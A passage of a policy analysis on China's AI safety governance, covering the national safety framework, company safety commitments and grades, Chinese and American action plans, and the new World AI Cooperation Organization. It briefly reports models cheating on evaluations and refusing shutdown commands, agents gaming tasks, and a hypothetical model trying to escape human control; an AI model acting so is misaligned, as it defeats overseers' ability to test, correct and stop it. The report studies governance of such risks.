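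Version 2.0's remedies are weaker than its account of the risks. In response to criminals using open-source models to train malicious ones, it proposes only that people do more to assess how security flaws spread from open-source models. Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), call this unsatisfying. The passage does not specify when a developer should withhold a model.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, gives the release date as 14 September 2026 and lists research institutes and companies among those that helped write it. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, says that the new version discusses real cases of models that cheated on evaluations and refused commands to shut down. The new version also has a detailed scheme for AI agents, under which an organisation should give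 each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, require human approval for high-risk actions, and cancel an agent's credentials when it goes out of use.

The same document lists content that threatens the state's ideological security as an AI risk. It also classifies supply-chain cuts caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of the technology. A company could therefore make real progress on the framework by filtering political content and buying Chinese chips, without testing whether its model can deceive people.

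The framework could gain force through technical standards, much as the rules on political content rely on a detailed testing standard. TC260 has published a 90-page report on agents that proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the 11 threats in the report are near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. AI Safety in China also sees some concern about loss of human control in the report's proposals for limiting agents' autonomy. Developers will have to act on the standards if regulators require compliance before a product can launch.

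CAICT's tests show how little happens without such a condition. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark. But Concordia AI reports that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of this range, and that CAICT has usually published results without naming the models. Companies register voluntarily and then receive certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. An earlier round covered 15 coding models, including some from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber-attacks (AI Safety in China). But if customers cannot tell which models did badly, the developers are under little pressure to fix them.

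### What the companies promised

Chinese developers have made two main sets of voluntary safety promises. One is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to assess their models throughout the models' life, set thresholds for severe risks, and not develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). They also agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks, which is the easiest commitment for outsiders to check. Z.AI was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*). Two others, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025).

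In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the second set of promises, which came from an industry alliance under CAICT and was closely modelled on the Seoul commitments. Scott Singer saw in them "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the West. The version reissued at WAIC in July 2025 included slightly more on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was not among its signatories. Nobody has explained why, and the omission does not prove that DeepSeek rejected the promises. But its absence mattered more than the added wording, because DeepSeek was then the most prominent Chinese developer.

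In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. A more recent index by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, provides a partial update. Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, the institute found no published safety framework from Z.AI, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Z.AI had therefore still not fulfilled the simplest part of its promise two years after Seoul. The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI.

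| Company | Commitment | Its own safety framework | Recent sign of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Seoul, May 2024 | None by June 2026 | Staged release of GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
| MiniMax and 01.AI | Seoul, February 2025 | Promise unfulfilled in October 2025, later status unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | None by June 2026 | 2025 report on alignment, red-teaming and content screening |
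| DeepSeek | Chinese commitments, December 2024, but not the 2025 version | None by June 2026 | Work to stop agents gaming their tasks, autumn 2026 |

Some companies do more than they have formally promised. The index's reviewers found that Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and that Z.AI had built some safety research into its products. In October 2026, AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that the start-up Moonshot AI's Kimi models had new curbs on cyber-attacks. Z.AI's joint framework with Concordia AI on open weights may also be a step towards a company policy. But it recommends good practice for open-weight developers in general, whereas the Seoul commitments call for each company to set out what would stop it from releasing a model.

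Chinese developers are usually more passive. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues observe in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not a research priority. The index's reviewers object to relying fully on government guidance for highly advanced AI, calling that strategy "complete passivity". Such reliance would be more defensible if the government's guidance on catastrophic risks were specific enough to follow. At present, the government gives companies a great deal of guidance on political content and very little on when a model is too dangerous to release.

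### Western promises, loosened but on paper

Western companies' safety commitments are also mostly voluntary, and several became weaker in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Measuring Chinese developers against Western promises as they stood in 2024 would therefore be unfair.

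The fair comparison is between companies that made the same promise. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American organisation that tests advanced models, counted twelve developers with published frontier safety policies in 2025, none of them Chinese. In November of that year, the Future of Life Institute judged in its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) that Anthropic had substantially put its framework into practice and that OpenAI was still doing so. The institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got. Compliance was uneven even among the leaders, but each had published a document that outsiders could hold it to.

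The 2026 index grades the frameworks themselves. Anthropic gets a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, while Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud each get a D− and DeepSeek an F. The French developer Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but has no published framework, and it also gets an F. Elon Musk's xAI has a framework but gets a D because its procedures don't link crossing a threshold to a decision about release. xAI's overall grade in the index is lower than those of Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud. The worst Western performers are no better than the Chinese ones, and the main gap is between four American developers and nearly everyone else.

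These grades are somewhat biased towards companies that publish a lot. A Chinese developer that reports its tests privately to a regulator would get little credit, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered the institute's survey. But the seven reviewers included Zeng Yi, who has no obvious reason to mark Chinese companies down. The reviewers also thought Z.AI's and Alibaba's grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety, so the index gives some credit for China's binding rules.

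The leading Western companies have weakened their promise to stop more than their other commitments, and keeping that promise would cost them money. In practice, they therefore differ less from Chinese companies than the grades suggest. Anthropic's framework can no longer be relied on to produce a unilateral pause, and a Chinese company without any framework may still delay a model, as Z.AI did. But Anthropic's earlier promise was in writing, so people could see the company retreat and criticise it. If DeepSeek lowered its internal standards, outsiders would have nothing to compare them with.

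Western governments are also starting to add legal force. Five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks, which the index links to approaching compliance deadlines in the US and the EU. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department went further and ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive citing national security. Like the controls under discussion in Beijing that summer, the order restricted foreigners' access to a powerful model, and it did not depend on any promise by the developer.

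## What the Global AI Governance Action Plan asks for

Premier Li Qiang announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan at WAIC on 26 July 2025, the same day that China proposed the organisation that became WAICO. The plan has no legal force, but it has a much wider audience than China's binding rules on AI, which mostly concern content and apply within China.

*China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), by the American standards body ANSI, traces the plan to the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. The initiative warns of risks that are hard to foresee and gives development and *anquan* equal weight. China still uses it, and submitted it to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025 as *Contribution by China* (2025). Fu Ying pointed out that the initiative had already advocated risk testing, so that part of the Action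 Plan was not new.

### Thirteen points, one of them on safety

The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) opens with six principles, followed by thirteen points. The fourth principle is "ensuring safety and controllability". The table places each point in the group that covers most of its requests.

| Group | Points | Number |
|---|---|---|
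| Development and access to technology | 1 (AI's opportunities), 2 (innovation), 3 (use across industries), 4 (digital infrastructure), 5 (open-source ecosystem), 6 (data supply), 7 (energy and environment), 9 (use in public services), 12 (capacity-building) | 9 |
| Standards | 8 (common technical standards and norms) | 1 |
| Safety | 10 (governance of AI safety) | 1 |
| Institutions | 11 (the UN's Global Digital Compact), 13 (forums for companies, researchers and governments) | 2 |

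By this rule, 69 percent of the points are about development and access, and 8 percent are about safety. The energy point is the hardest to place because it partly concerns AI's harm to the environment, but moving it would still leave eight points on development. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), a sympathetic article by a Fudan University researcher, also puts development at the centre of the plan.

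Counting points somewhat understates the plan's attention to safety. Point 10 is the longest of the 13, with about 160 of their roughly 1,400 English words, or 12 percent. Five other points each include a smaller safety task: safety guidelines for open-source communities, technical standards for security, regular safety assessments of AI in public services, safety cooperation between companies, and platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments.

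Mutual recognition may be the most practical of these ideas. A small country that imports a model will rarely have the experts to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, but it could rely on tests from Beijing or London. Exporters would benefit too, because a test at home could clear a model for use abroad. But the importing country's safety would depend on the quality of the foreign test.

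### Who would do the safety work

All six sentences of point 10 begin with "We need to" without saying who "we" are, and none includes a deadline or a sum of money. The requests differ mainly in how much governments would have to decide before anyone could carry them out.

Point 10 first calls for "timely risk assessment" and measures to prevent and respond to risks, which should lead to a widely recognised framework for safety governance. A developer, a regulator or an outside institute could do the assessment. "Timely" could mean before a model's release or soon after problems first appear. The difference matters most for open-weight models.

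The plan calls for "a risk testing and evaluation system" and proposes exploring tiered management, with stricter treatment for riskier systems. Liu praises this as an improvement on one set of rules for all systems. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's green, yellow and red zones show one way tiers could work, but the plan has no tiers or thresholds of its own. It also leaves open whether there should be one international testing system or many national ones, and whether developers would have to give testers access to unreleased models.

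The plan also calls for sharing information about AI safety risks and threats, and for developing emergency responses. The most valuable information would often embarrass whoever had it, such as a developer whose model had deceived its testers. A working system for sharing it would need a list of events to report, someone to receive the reports, and protection for trade secrets. Emergency response would need someone with the authority to restrict a model, which is difficult to arrange even within one country.

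On research, the plan calls for more investment in technology and for better interpretability (how well people can understand why a system behaves as it does), transparency and safety. It gives no amount or starting level, so nobody can check whether investment has risen enough. A government could also claim to have met the call for investment by funding ordinary product development.

The remaining requests are for better data security, ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse, and open platforms for sharing good practice. They are sensible, but they deal with familiar internet problems as much as with advanced AI.

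The plan mentions neither catastrophic risk nor loss of control. Its nearest term is "controllability", which is as ambiguous as earlier Chinese calls for "human control". Five months earlier, CnAISDA's founding initiative had called for red lines, early warning of "catastrophic or existential risks" and curbs on dangerous models. The Action Plan includes none of these, though it shares several of the initiative's more conventional proposals.

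The likely reason for the omission is that the plan's drafters cared more about access to AI than about its most extreme dangers. Diplomatic caution may also have played a part, since a text that seeks support from many governments may need milder language than one by a group of scientists. But caution doesn't fully explain the omission, because China had already accepted a warning of catastrophe in the Bletchley declaration.

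### A conference document

According to the foreign ministry, the conference and its High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance published the Action Plan. Liu says China and "global partners" initiated it, but does not name the partners. The published text has no list of signatories, no procedure for joining and no means of checking compliance, so it does not bind anyone, including China.

Wu finds the same weakness in the plan's environmental promises, which lack transparent carbon accounting or independent verification. A non-binding text can still influence later agreements if negotiators copy its wording, but they could easily copy the plan's vagueness about safety too.

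### The American plan of three days earlier

The United States published its own AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, an article from the law firm McDermott, describes the plan as a set of non-binding policy goals. The White House's official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens by describing a race for "global dominance" and has 30 headings in three parts. Like the Chinese plan, it encourages open-source AI, wider use of AI and new infrastructure. One of its headings is about countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

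The American plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", as the law firm Steptoe observes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, but it covers much of the substance. Six of its 30 headings, or 20 percent, are mainly about reducing dangers: interpretability, control and robustness; evaluations; secure design of AI; incident response; national security risks in frontier models; and biosecurity. This percentage is only roughly comparable to the Chinese one, because the headings vary in weight and evaluations can measure usefulness as well as danger.

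The American plan is more specific about control. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes a proposed programme on interpretability, control and robustness under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research. The stated reason is that unpredictable AI systems are hard to use when national security is at stake. Under the plan, federal agencies should also hold a "hackathon" in which outsiders look for vulnerabilities in AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI, which studies AI policy, expects all three of the plan's recommended actions on interpretability to help secure frontier AI. It also welcomes the focus on standards from CAISI and other agencies.

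This research has a military motive but could still be useful for safety, since a method that keeps a weapons-planning system from acting unpredictably might also help keep a commercial model under control. The American plan gives a named agency responsibility for a problem that the Chinese plan never mentions, so comparing the two by searching for the words "AI safety" would be very misleading.

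The comparison is somewhat unfair to China, because a president can direct federal agencies but no government can direct the whole world. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, the American document applies mainly to the government, not to private companies. A closer Chinese equivalent is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which mainly encourages the use of AI in almost every industry from 2025 to 2035. China's most detailed domestic guidance on AI's dangers is in the separate AI Safety Governance Framework. Neither country's plan relies on new legal duties for developers to test frontier models.

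### A year of projects, mostly on access

On the day the Action Plan came out, Shanghai launched a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance to work on capacity-building and policy coordination (Shanghai government, *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025*, 2025). A year later the centre, at Fudan University, published a long review of what had followed. The review, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), claims that global governance has moved from principles to institutions, capacity-building and projects. It is detailed, but the centre is hardly an independent judge because its mission is so close to the plan's.

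Most of the projects concern access. In October 2025, 38 people from 21 countries attended a workshop in Shanghai on governance, ethics, industrial uses and education. By April 2026, seven countries had deployed Mazu, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather. Huawei agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people. Developers in Uganda used Alibaba's open Qwen 3 to build a model that covers 31 local languages.

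These projects could do a lot of good. A flood warning may save more lives this year than any test for deceptive AI. But the projects don't give the countries involved a way to find out whether a frontier model is dangerous.

The most relevant follow-up to point 10 is a planned China-ASEAN AI Safety Network. Ministers agreed to promote its launch, and its members would cooperate on safety assessment, early warning of risks from models, deepfake detection and emergency response. This is only an agreement and involves no testing yet, but the planned work is closer to that of a safety institute than anything in the Shanghai workshop. Yao also counts version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework as progress, but that is guidance for use in China.

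The easiest request to check is the one for two new bodies. The UN has acted on it by setting up a scientific panel of 40 experts and holding the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. China supported both, but they also needed the agreement of many other countries.

It is difficult to tell how much the Action Plan caused. Companies had commercial reasons to expand abroad, and one of Yao's examples, an AI model from China's state electricity company, came out in December 2024, seven months before the plan. Yao's review is better evidence that Chinese policy generally aims to spread AI.

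### Eight actions in July 2026

On 17 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan. Trivium China, a research firm, notes in *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) that the plan does not name WAICO, but calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". The newspaper 新京报 (Beijing News) printed the Chinese text in *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》公布* (2026).

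Five of its eight actions are about development and access: data, computing power, open-source AI, use across industries, and training. The other three cover standards, safety and ethics. Some offers, such as computing services for developing countries, are more definite than those in the 2025 plan, and the text adds cooperation on AI's effects on employment. It still has no deadlines or budget.

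Safety's share rose slightly, but the safety content became weaker. Safety was one of 13 points in 2025 and one of eight actions in 2026. By length, it rose from about 12 percent of the English text in 2025 to about 15 percent of the Chinese text in 2026, although comparing lengths across languages is inexact.

| Safety task | Action Plan, July 2025 | Cooperation plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | "Timely" assessment, with measures to prevent and respond to risks | Absent |
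| Testing | A system for risk testing and evaluation | Absent |
| Stricter treatment of riskier systems | Something to explore | Absent |
| Shared information and emergency response | For AI safety risks and threats | For cybersecurity threats |
| Research | More investment, with better interpretability, transparency and safety | Research on the same three qualities, without a call for investment |
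| Misuse | Prevention through traceable services | Prevention, without a method |
| Good practice | Open platforms for sharing it | Open platforms for sharing it |

Under the 2025 text, shared information could have included a finding that a model had tried to escape human control. Read strictly, the 2026 text would cover such a finding only if it also counted as a cybersecurity threat (网络安全威胁). The loss of testing is more serious, because testing is the main work of a safety institute and the area where Chinese laboratories have made the most visible progress.

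A balance between development and security is hard to find in the plan's contents, although Pan Helin, a member of an industry ministry expert committee, told the Global Times that the plan strikes one (*China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development*, 2026).

English-language coverage of the plan did not emphasize safety. Xinhua translated the safety action as cooperation on "AI security and governance" in *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) and on "AI safety governance" in *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), which the Shanghai government republished, listed five of the eight areas and omitted safety. This suggests that Chinese officials did not use the word "safety" mainly to impress foreigners. They seem to have expected foreign readers, particularly in developing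 countries, to care more about computing power and open models than about safety.

Some of the missing material reappeared the same day in an action plan on international AI ethics governance. The plan, guided by the industry ministry, includes "categorized and tiered risk prevention and control", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). It also covers ethics throughout an AI system's life, flexible governance, cooperation across the industry and a supportive social environment. The ministry promised to work with international organisations to put the plan into practice, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China unveils international AI ethics governance action plan at Shanghai conference*.

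The ethics plan is a reason to doubt that China has abandoned tiered controls, but its five named areas do not include testing advanced models. Between July 2025 and July 2026, China's main cooperation plan came to devote slightly more space to safety but dropped most of the safety tasks that a testing institute could carry out.

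## The mandate, members and first months of the World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO's powers come from the agreement that 29 states signed in Shanghai the day before China issued its July 2026 cooperation plan. The plan reads like a list of tasks for WAICO, but the agreement determines who votes, who pays, and whether the organisation could ever take up the safety tasks that the plan left out.

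### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. According to some early coverage, safety would be a large part of its work. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described a body that would set inclusive standards on "safety, ethics and interoperability" and offer training, research partnerships and open-source models.

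Xi Jinping raised the proposal on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes this as the first time he had put it to a multilateral summit. Xi hoped the organisation would provide "public goods" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

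Russia offered its support within days. RIA Novosti (2025) reported on 4 November that Russia and China had promised in a joint communiqué to work together on founding the organisation. Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi the following February, according to Interfax (2026). But no country formally announced that it would join until the signing, as TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports.

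Deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan attended the ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed two weeks later, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members, according to the financial news outlet Yicai (2026), but he did not name the newest one.

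China ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, when the Standing Committee of its legislature approved it along with laws on corruption, water and Antarctica (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)). The decision, which Beijing Daily (2026) printed in full, is a single sentence with no reservations. Guo said that China was the first country to ratify.

### What the agreement provides

The most detailed legal commentary is by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece. He describes a short treaty that leaves much of the detail to later rules.

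| Subject | What the agreement provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Any state may apply, and the Council approves applications | Criteria for approval |
| Organs | A Council of all members, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat | The powers of the Council's chair |
| Decisions | Consensus, or a two-thirds majority if consensus fails | The Council's rules of procedure |
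| Money | Annual contributions, outside donations and income from projects | The amounts and the financial rules |
| Entry into force | Three ratifications | How many signatories will ratify, and when |
| Withdrawal | Written notice of at least a year, with existing obligations still due | |

The voting rules do not give China formal control. Magliveras mentions no Chinese veto and gives each member one vote in his calculations. The Council can meet if two-thirds of the members attend. If it cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 29 July signatories were members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes could then pass a proposal. With 38 members, the figures would be 26 and 18.

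Magliveras gives a minimum of 13 votes for an organisation of 29, but that works only if one of the 20 members present abstains. In his most alarming example, the organisation has only three members and two could hold a meeting. He warns that one vote in favour would then be enough, but this too would be true only if the other member abstained. His broader worry is still reasonable, because a WAICO with three members would be an international organisation mostly in name.

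Influence is more likely to come from money and staff. The agreement bases annual contributions on members' existing classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, which has a separate class for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider how developed a country is and how much it can afford. This should keep membership cheap for poor countries, but most members will probably contribute little as a result.

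WAICO may therefore depend on other sources of funding. It can take money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and can earn "lawful revenue" from cooperative projects. For example, a Chinese cloud company could pay for a programme that trains officials to use its services. The Council must approve each donation, and no donation may distort the organisation's purposes. But such a programme would arguably serve one of those purposes, which is to make AI technology more accessible.

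Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could produce binding principles on AI without a further treaty, but he does not cite an article that gives the Council this power. The functions he lists suggest a weaker role, in which WAICO would "align and coordinate" national strategies, rules and standards, build consensus and share good practice. Under that wording, a member that ignored a WAICO standard would probably face no legal consequences.

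### A safety purpose without a safety function

The treaty has four purposes: to develop AI that is available to all, to expand cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access between countries, and to jointly address AI's risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. Safety therefore has a firmer place in the treaty than in the goals Ma Zhaoxu set out in July 2025.

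The list of functions is less encouraging, because it does not include testing models, collecting reports of dangerous incidents or helping members respond to an emergency. WAICO is to match countries that supply AI with countries that need it, build capacity, coordinate rules and standards, promote joint research and open-source development, support global governance in line with the UN's work, and cooperate with other international organisations. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists capacity-building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN as WAICO's three work priorities.

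Members that wanted a safety programme could still create one. Common tests for dangerous capabilities would fit under technical standards, and the Council can set up subsidiary bodies without amending the treaty. With 38 members, as few as 18 votes could create a group to test models. The group would need skilled people and access to models, which few members other than China could provide.

The treaty limits WAICO to civilian AI, so the organisation could discuss a commercial chatbot that helps someone make a weapon but probably not a weapon that uses AI.

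At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more on safety than the treaty's listed functions cover. According to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of the event, he called for governance standards on model testing, risk identification and liability that countries would recognise across borders. Chinese testers discussed much the same thing the next day, when they presented their work to foreign delegates at CnAISDA's meeting. Nobody appears to have proposed that WAICO and CnAISDA work on such standards together.

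### Whether WAICO legally exists yet

The Russian business site Klerk (2026) reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026 and that the Russian foreign ministry has published the text. But it gives the same date for decree No. 1532, by which the Russian government accepted the agreement.

The decree's effective date is almost certainly 26 November. The state broadcaster's site Vesti.ru (2026) reported on 18 November that the decree had appeared on the government's official portal. Russian government decrees commonly take effect once seven full days have passed after publication, which gives 26 November when counted from 18 November.

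The agreement could also have taken effect that day only if a third state had ratified it in time. China was the first to ratify, and Russia is the only other country known to have completed its domestic procedure. After the decree, Russia's foreign ministry still had to notify China, which keeps the official record of who has joined. The regional news agency Tatar-inform (2026) also reported that the decree instructed the ministry to do so. Klerk most likely applied the date of the Russian decree to the whole agreement. A third country may have ratified unnoticed, but until there is evidence of this, it is safer to treat WAICO as an organisation still in preparation.

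Guo similarly said on 9 November that ratification showed China's commitment to the preparatory process and that China would now push for the organisation to begin operating. The low threshold should make this quick, since a single further ratification might be enough. It could also leave WAICO operating for some time with a small fraction of the countries that signed.

### One frontier developer among the members

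This table groups the members by region. It follows SESEC's list, which counts Russia as part of Asia and omits the unnamed 38th member.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
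| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

None of the 37 countries belongs to the G7 or the EU. India, which has a large technology industry and often presents itself as a voice of developing countries, is also missing, as are South Korea and Singapore. Kenya is the only country on the list that also belongs to the international network of safety institutes, which makes it the one obvious channel between the two groups.

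The 37 members have about 40 percent of the world's population by ordinary population figures, and more than two-fifths of those people are in China. SESEC passes on a more generous Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population.

China is the only member that clearly develops frontier models. Russia has its own large language models, as its deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko pointed out on the day of the signing. But a presentation by Russia's Ministry of Economic Development names only the United States and China as leaders. It places Russia with India, the EU, South Korea and Japan among the countries trying to catch up, and describes Southeast Asia, Africa and South America as consumers that follow one of the leaders. The consumer category is too crude for Brazil or Malaysia, whose companies and universities do develop AI, but it is accurate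 enough for the most capable models.

Only one WAICO member has frontier AI developers, so rival frontier developers cannot use the organization to agree to restrain themselves. A treaty on dangerous models would also need to include at least the United States.

Members other than China will mostly use models built by Chinese or American companies, and they could use the organization to make joint demands as customers. For example, they could refuse to buy a model for government use unless its developer had published test results. China would find such a request harder to dismiss from 30 friendly governments than from Washington. No member is known to have proposed this, and many currently seem more worried about having too little AI than about its dangers.

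Russia's reasons for joining are partly commercial. Grigorenko expected membership to help promote Russian products in foreign markets, and wanted clear rules for technologies that operate across borders. The Russian foreign ministry promised to help improve the organisation so that it reflects the interests of all its members, according to a TASS report carried by Rambler (2026). China will therefore have at least one partner that wants to sell technology through WAICO as well as buy it.

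### The meeting in Beijing and Iran's proposal

WAICO's members held their first meeting in Beijing in November 2026. The fullest account is Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, which focuses on Iran and wrongly includes it among the countries that signed on 16 July.

Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, an official in the Iranian vice-presidency for science, argued that AI can have both peaceful and harmful uses, so countries need to balance technical progress, ethics and deployment so that none holds back the others. He said some members had welcomed the idea.

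This is the first known proposal to give part of WAICO a task related to safety, but it is vague. "Ethics" could include tests for deception and misuse, but it could equally mean fairness, religious values or equal access to chips. Fatemizadeh's wish that ethics should not hinder progress suggests that the department would have little power to delay anything. Tehran Times reports no decision, and the meeting could not legally have created a department if the agreement was not yet in force.

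Iran was more definite about access. Mohammad Reza Ghaebi of the foreign ministry called for fair and affordable access to models, computing power and infrastructure, and criticised technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", by which Iranian officials usually mean American sanctions. A small African country such as Lesotho may lack the money to buy advanced chips, but Iran also faces governments that want to prevent their sale. If WAICO treated both as cases of unequal access, its capacity-building could become a way around export controls, which would make Western participation even less likely.

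Ghaebi also asked the international community to take military AI much more seriously. He said that American and Israeli use of AI in the war against Iran had led to the deaths of 168 students at an elementary school. WAICO is limited to civilian AI, so it has little scope to respond, whether or not the allegation is true. But it will have trouble avoiding the subject of military AI at its meetings, since Iran and Russia have both recently fought wars and the same model can serve civilian and military users.

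### Invitations to Brussels and Washington

China has invited governments that did not sign. In October 2026, the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.az relayed a report by the Brussels publication Rapporteur that Beijing had asked the European Commission to join. The Commission had told experts from the EU's member states about the invitation that week. No outlet has reported whether the Commission accepted or refused.

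It is unclear how the Commission could join, because membership is open only to states. An offer of observer status is more plausible, since SESEC writes that the Council may grant it to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. That would commit the EU to little and let its officials see draft standards early. It could also let China present the organisation as much less one-sided than its membership suggests.

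Magliveras thinks the EU will never be interested in WAICO, partly because it already has binding rules in its AI Act. Russia also has an AI law, in force since 1 September 2026 according to Klerk, yet it joined without apparent difficulty, so the EU's ties to Washington probably matter more. The EU has already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative from late 2025 to secure AI supply chains, which some observers see as WAICO's rival.

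China invited the United States more publicly. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that China hoped other countries, including the US, would join. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which summarises a *South China Morning Post* article, dates this appeal to just before Donald Trump's visit to Shenzhen for the November 2026 APEC summit. Xie argued that the two countries could cooperate on AI while competing.

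No American reply is known. Acceptance would be a remarkable reversal after the State Department's draft letter to 35 governments. Even if nobody expected the United States to accept, the invitation helped China present WAICO as open to everyone and leave Washington responsible for staying outside.

Chinese officials have not always described the organisation as so open. On the evening of the signing, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Pakistani counterpart that China was building it with "like-minded countries" (志同道合國家), as 吳真銘 (2026) reported for the Hong Kong outlet HK01. The agreement sets no political test for members, but a government considering membership would have reason to wonder which description is more accurate.

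### Xi's offers to developing countries

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after the signing. He called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and presented it as China's answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, which The Business Times took as an obvious reply to American policy.

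In the same speech where he spoke of "loss of control", Xi promised better laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", in Caixin Global's summary. His promises to other countries were more concrete. Over five years, China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries and deploy the Mazu weather-warning system in 30 countries. It would also set up centres for cooperation on AI applications with six regional and political groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

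China's offer of 5,000 places over five years comes to 1,000 a year. If they all went to WAICO's other 37 members, each country could send about 27 people a year, but the offer is open to developing countries in general. That number would be valuable to a small ministry with no AI specialists but would do little for the workforce of Indonesia or Brazil. Huawei has agreed to train 20,000 young people in Peru alone, four times the total in China's offer.

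Other leaders at the conference also asked for practical help. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted developing countries to have wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia and wanted governance to cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics. Thailand is not known to have signed the agreement, but its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, asked for AI to fight online fraud and human trafficking.

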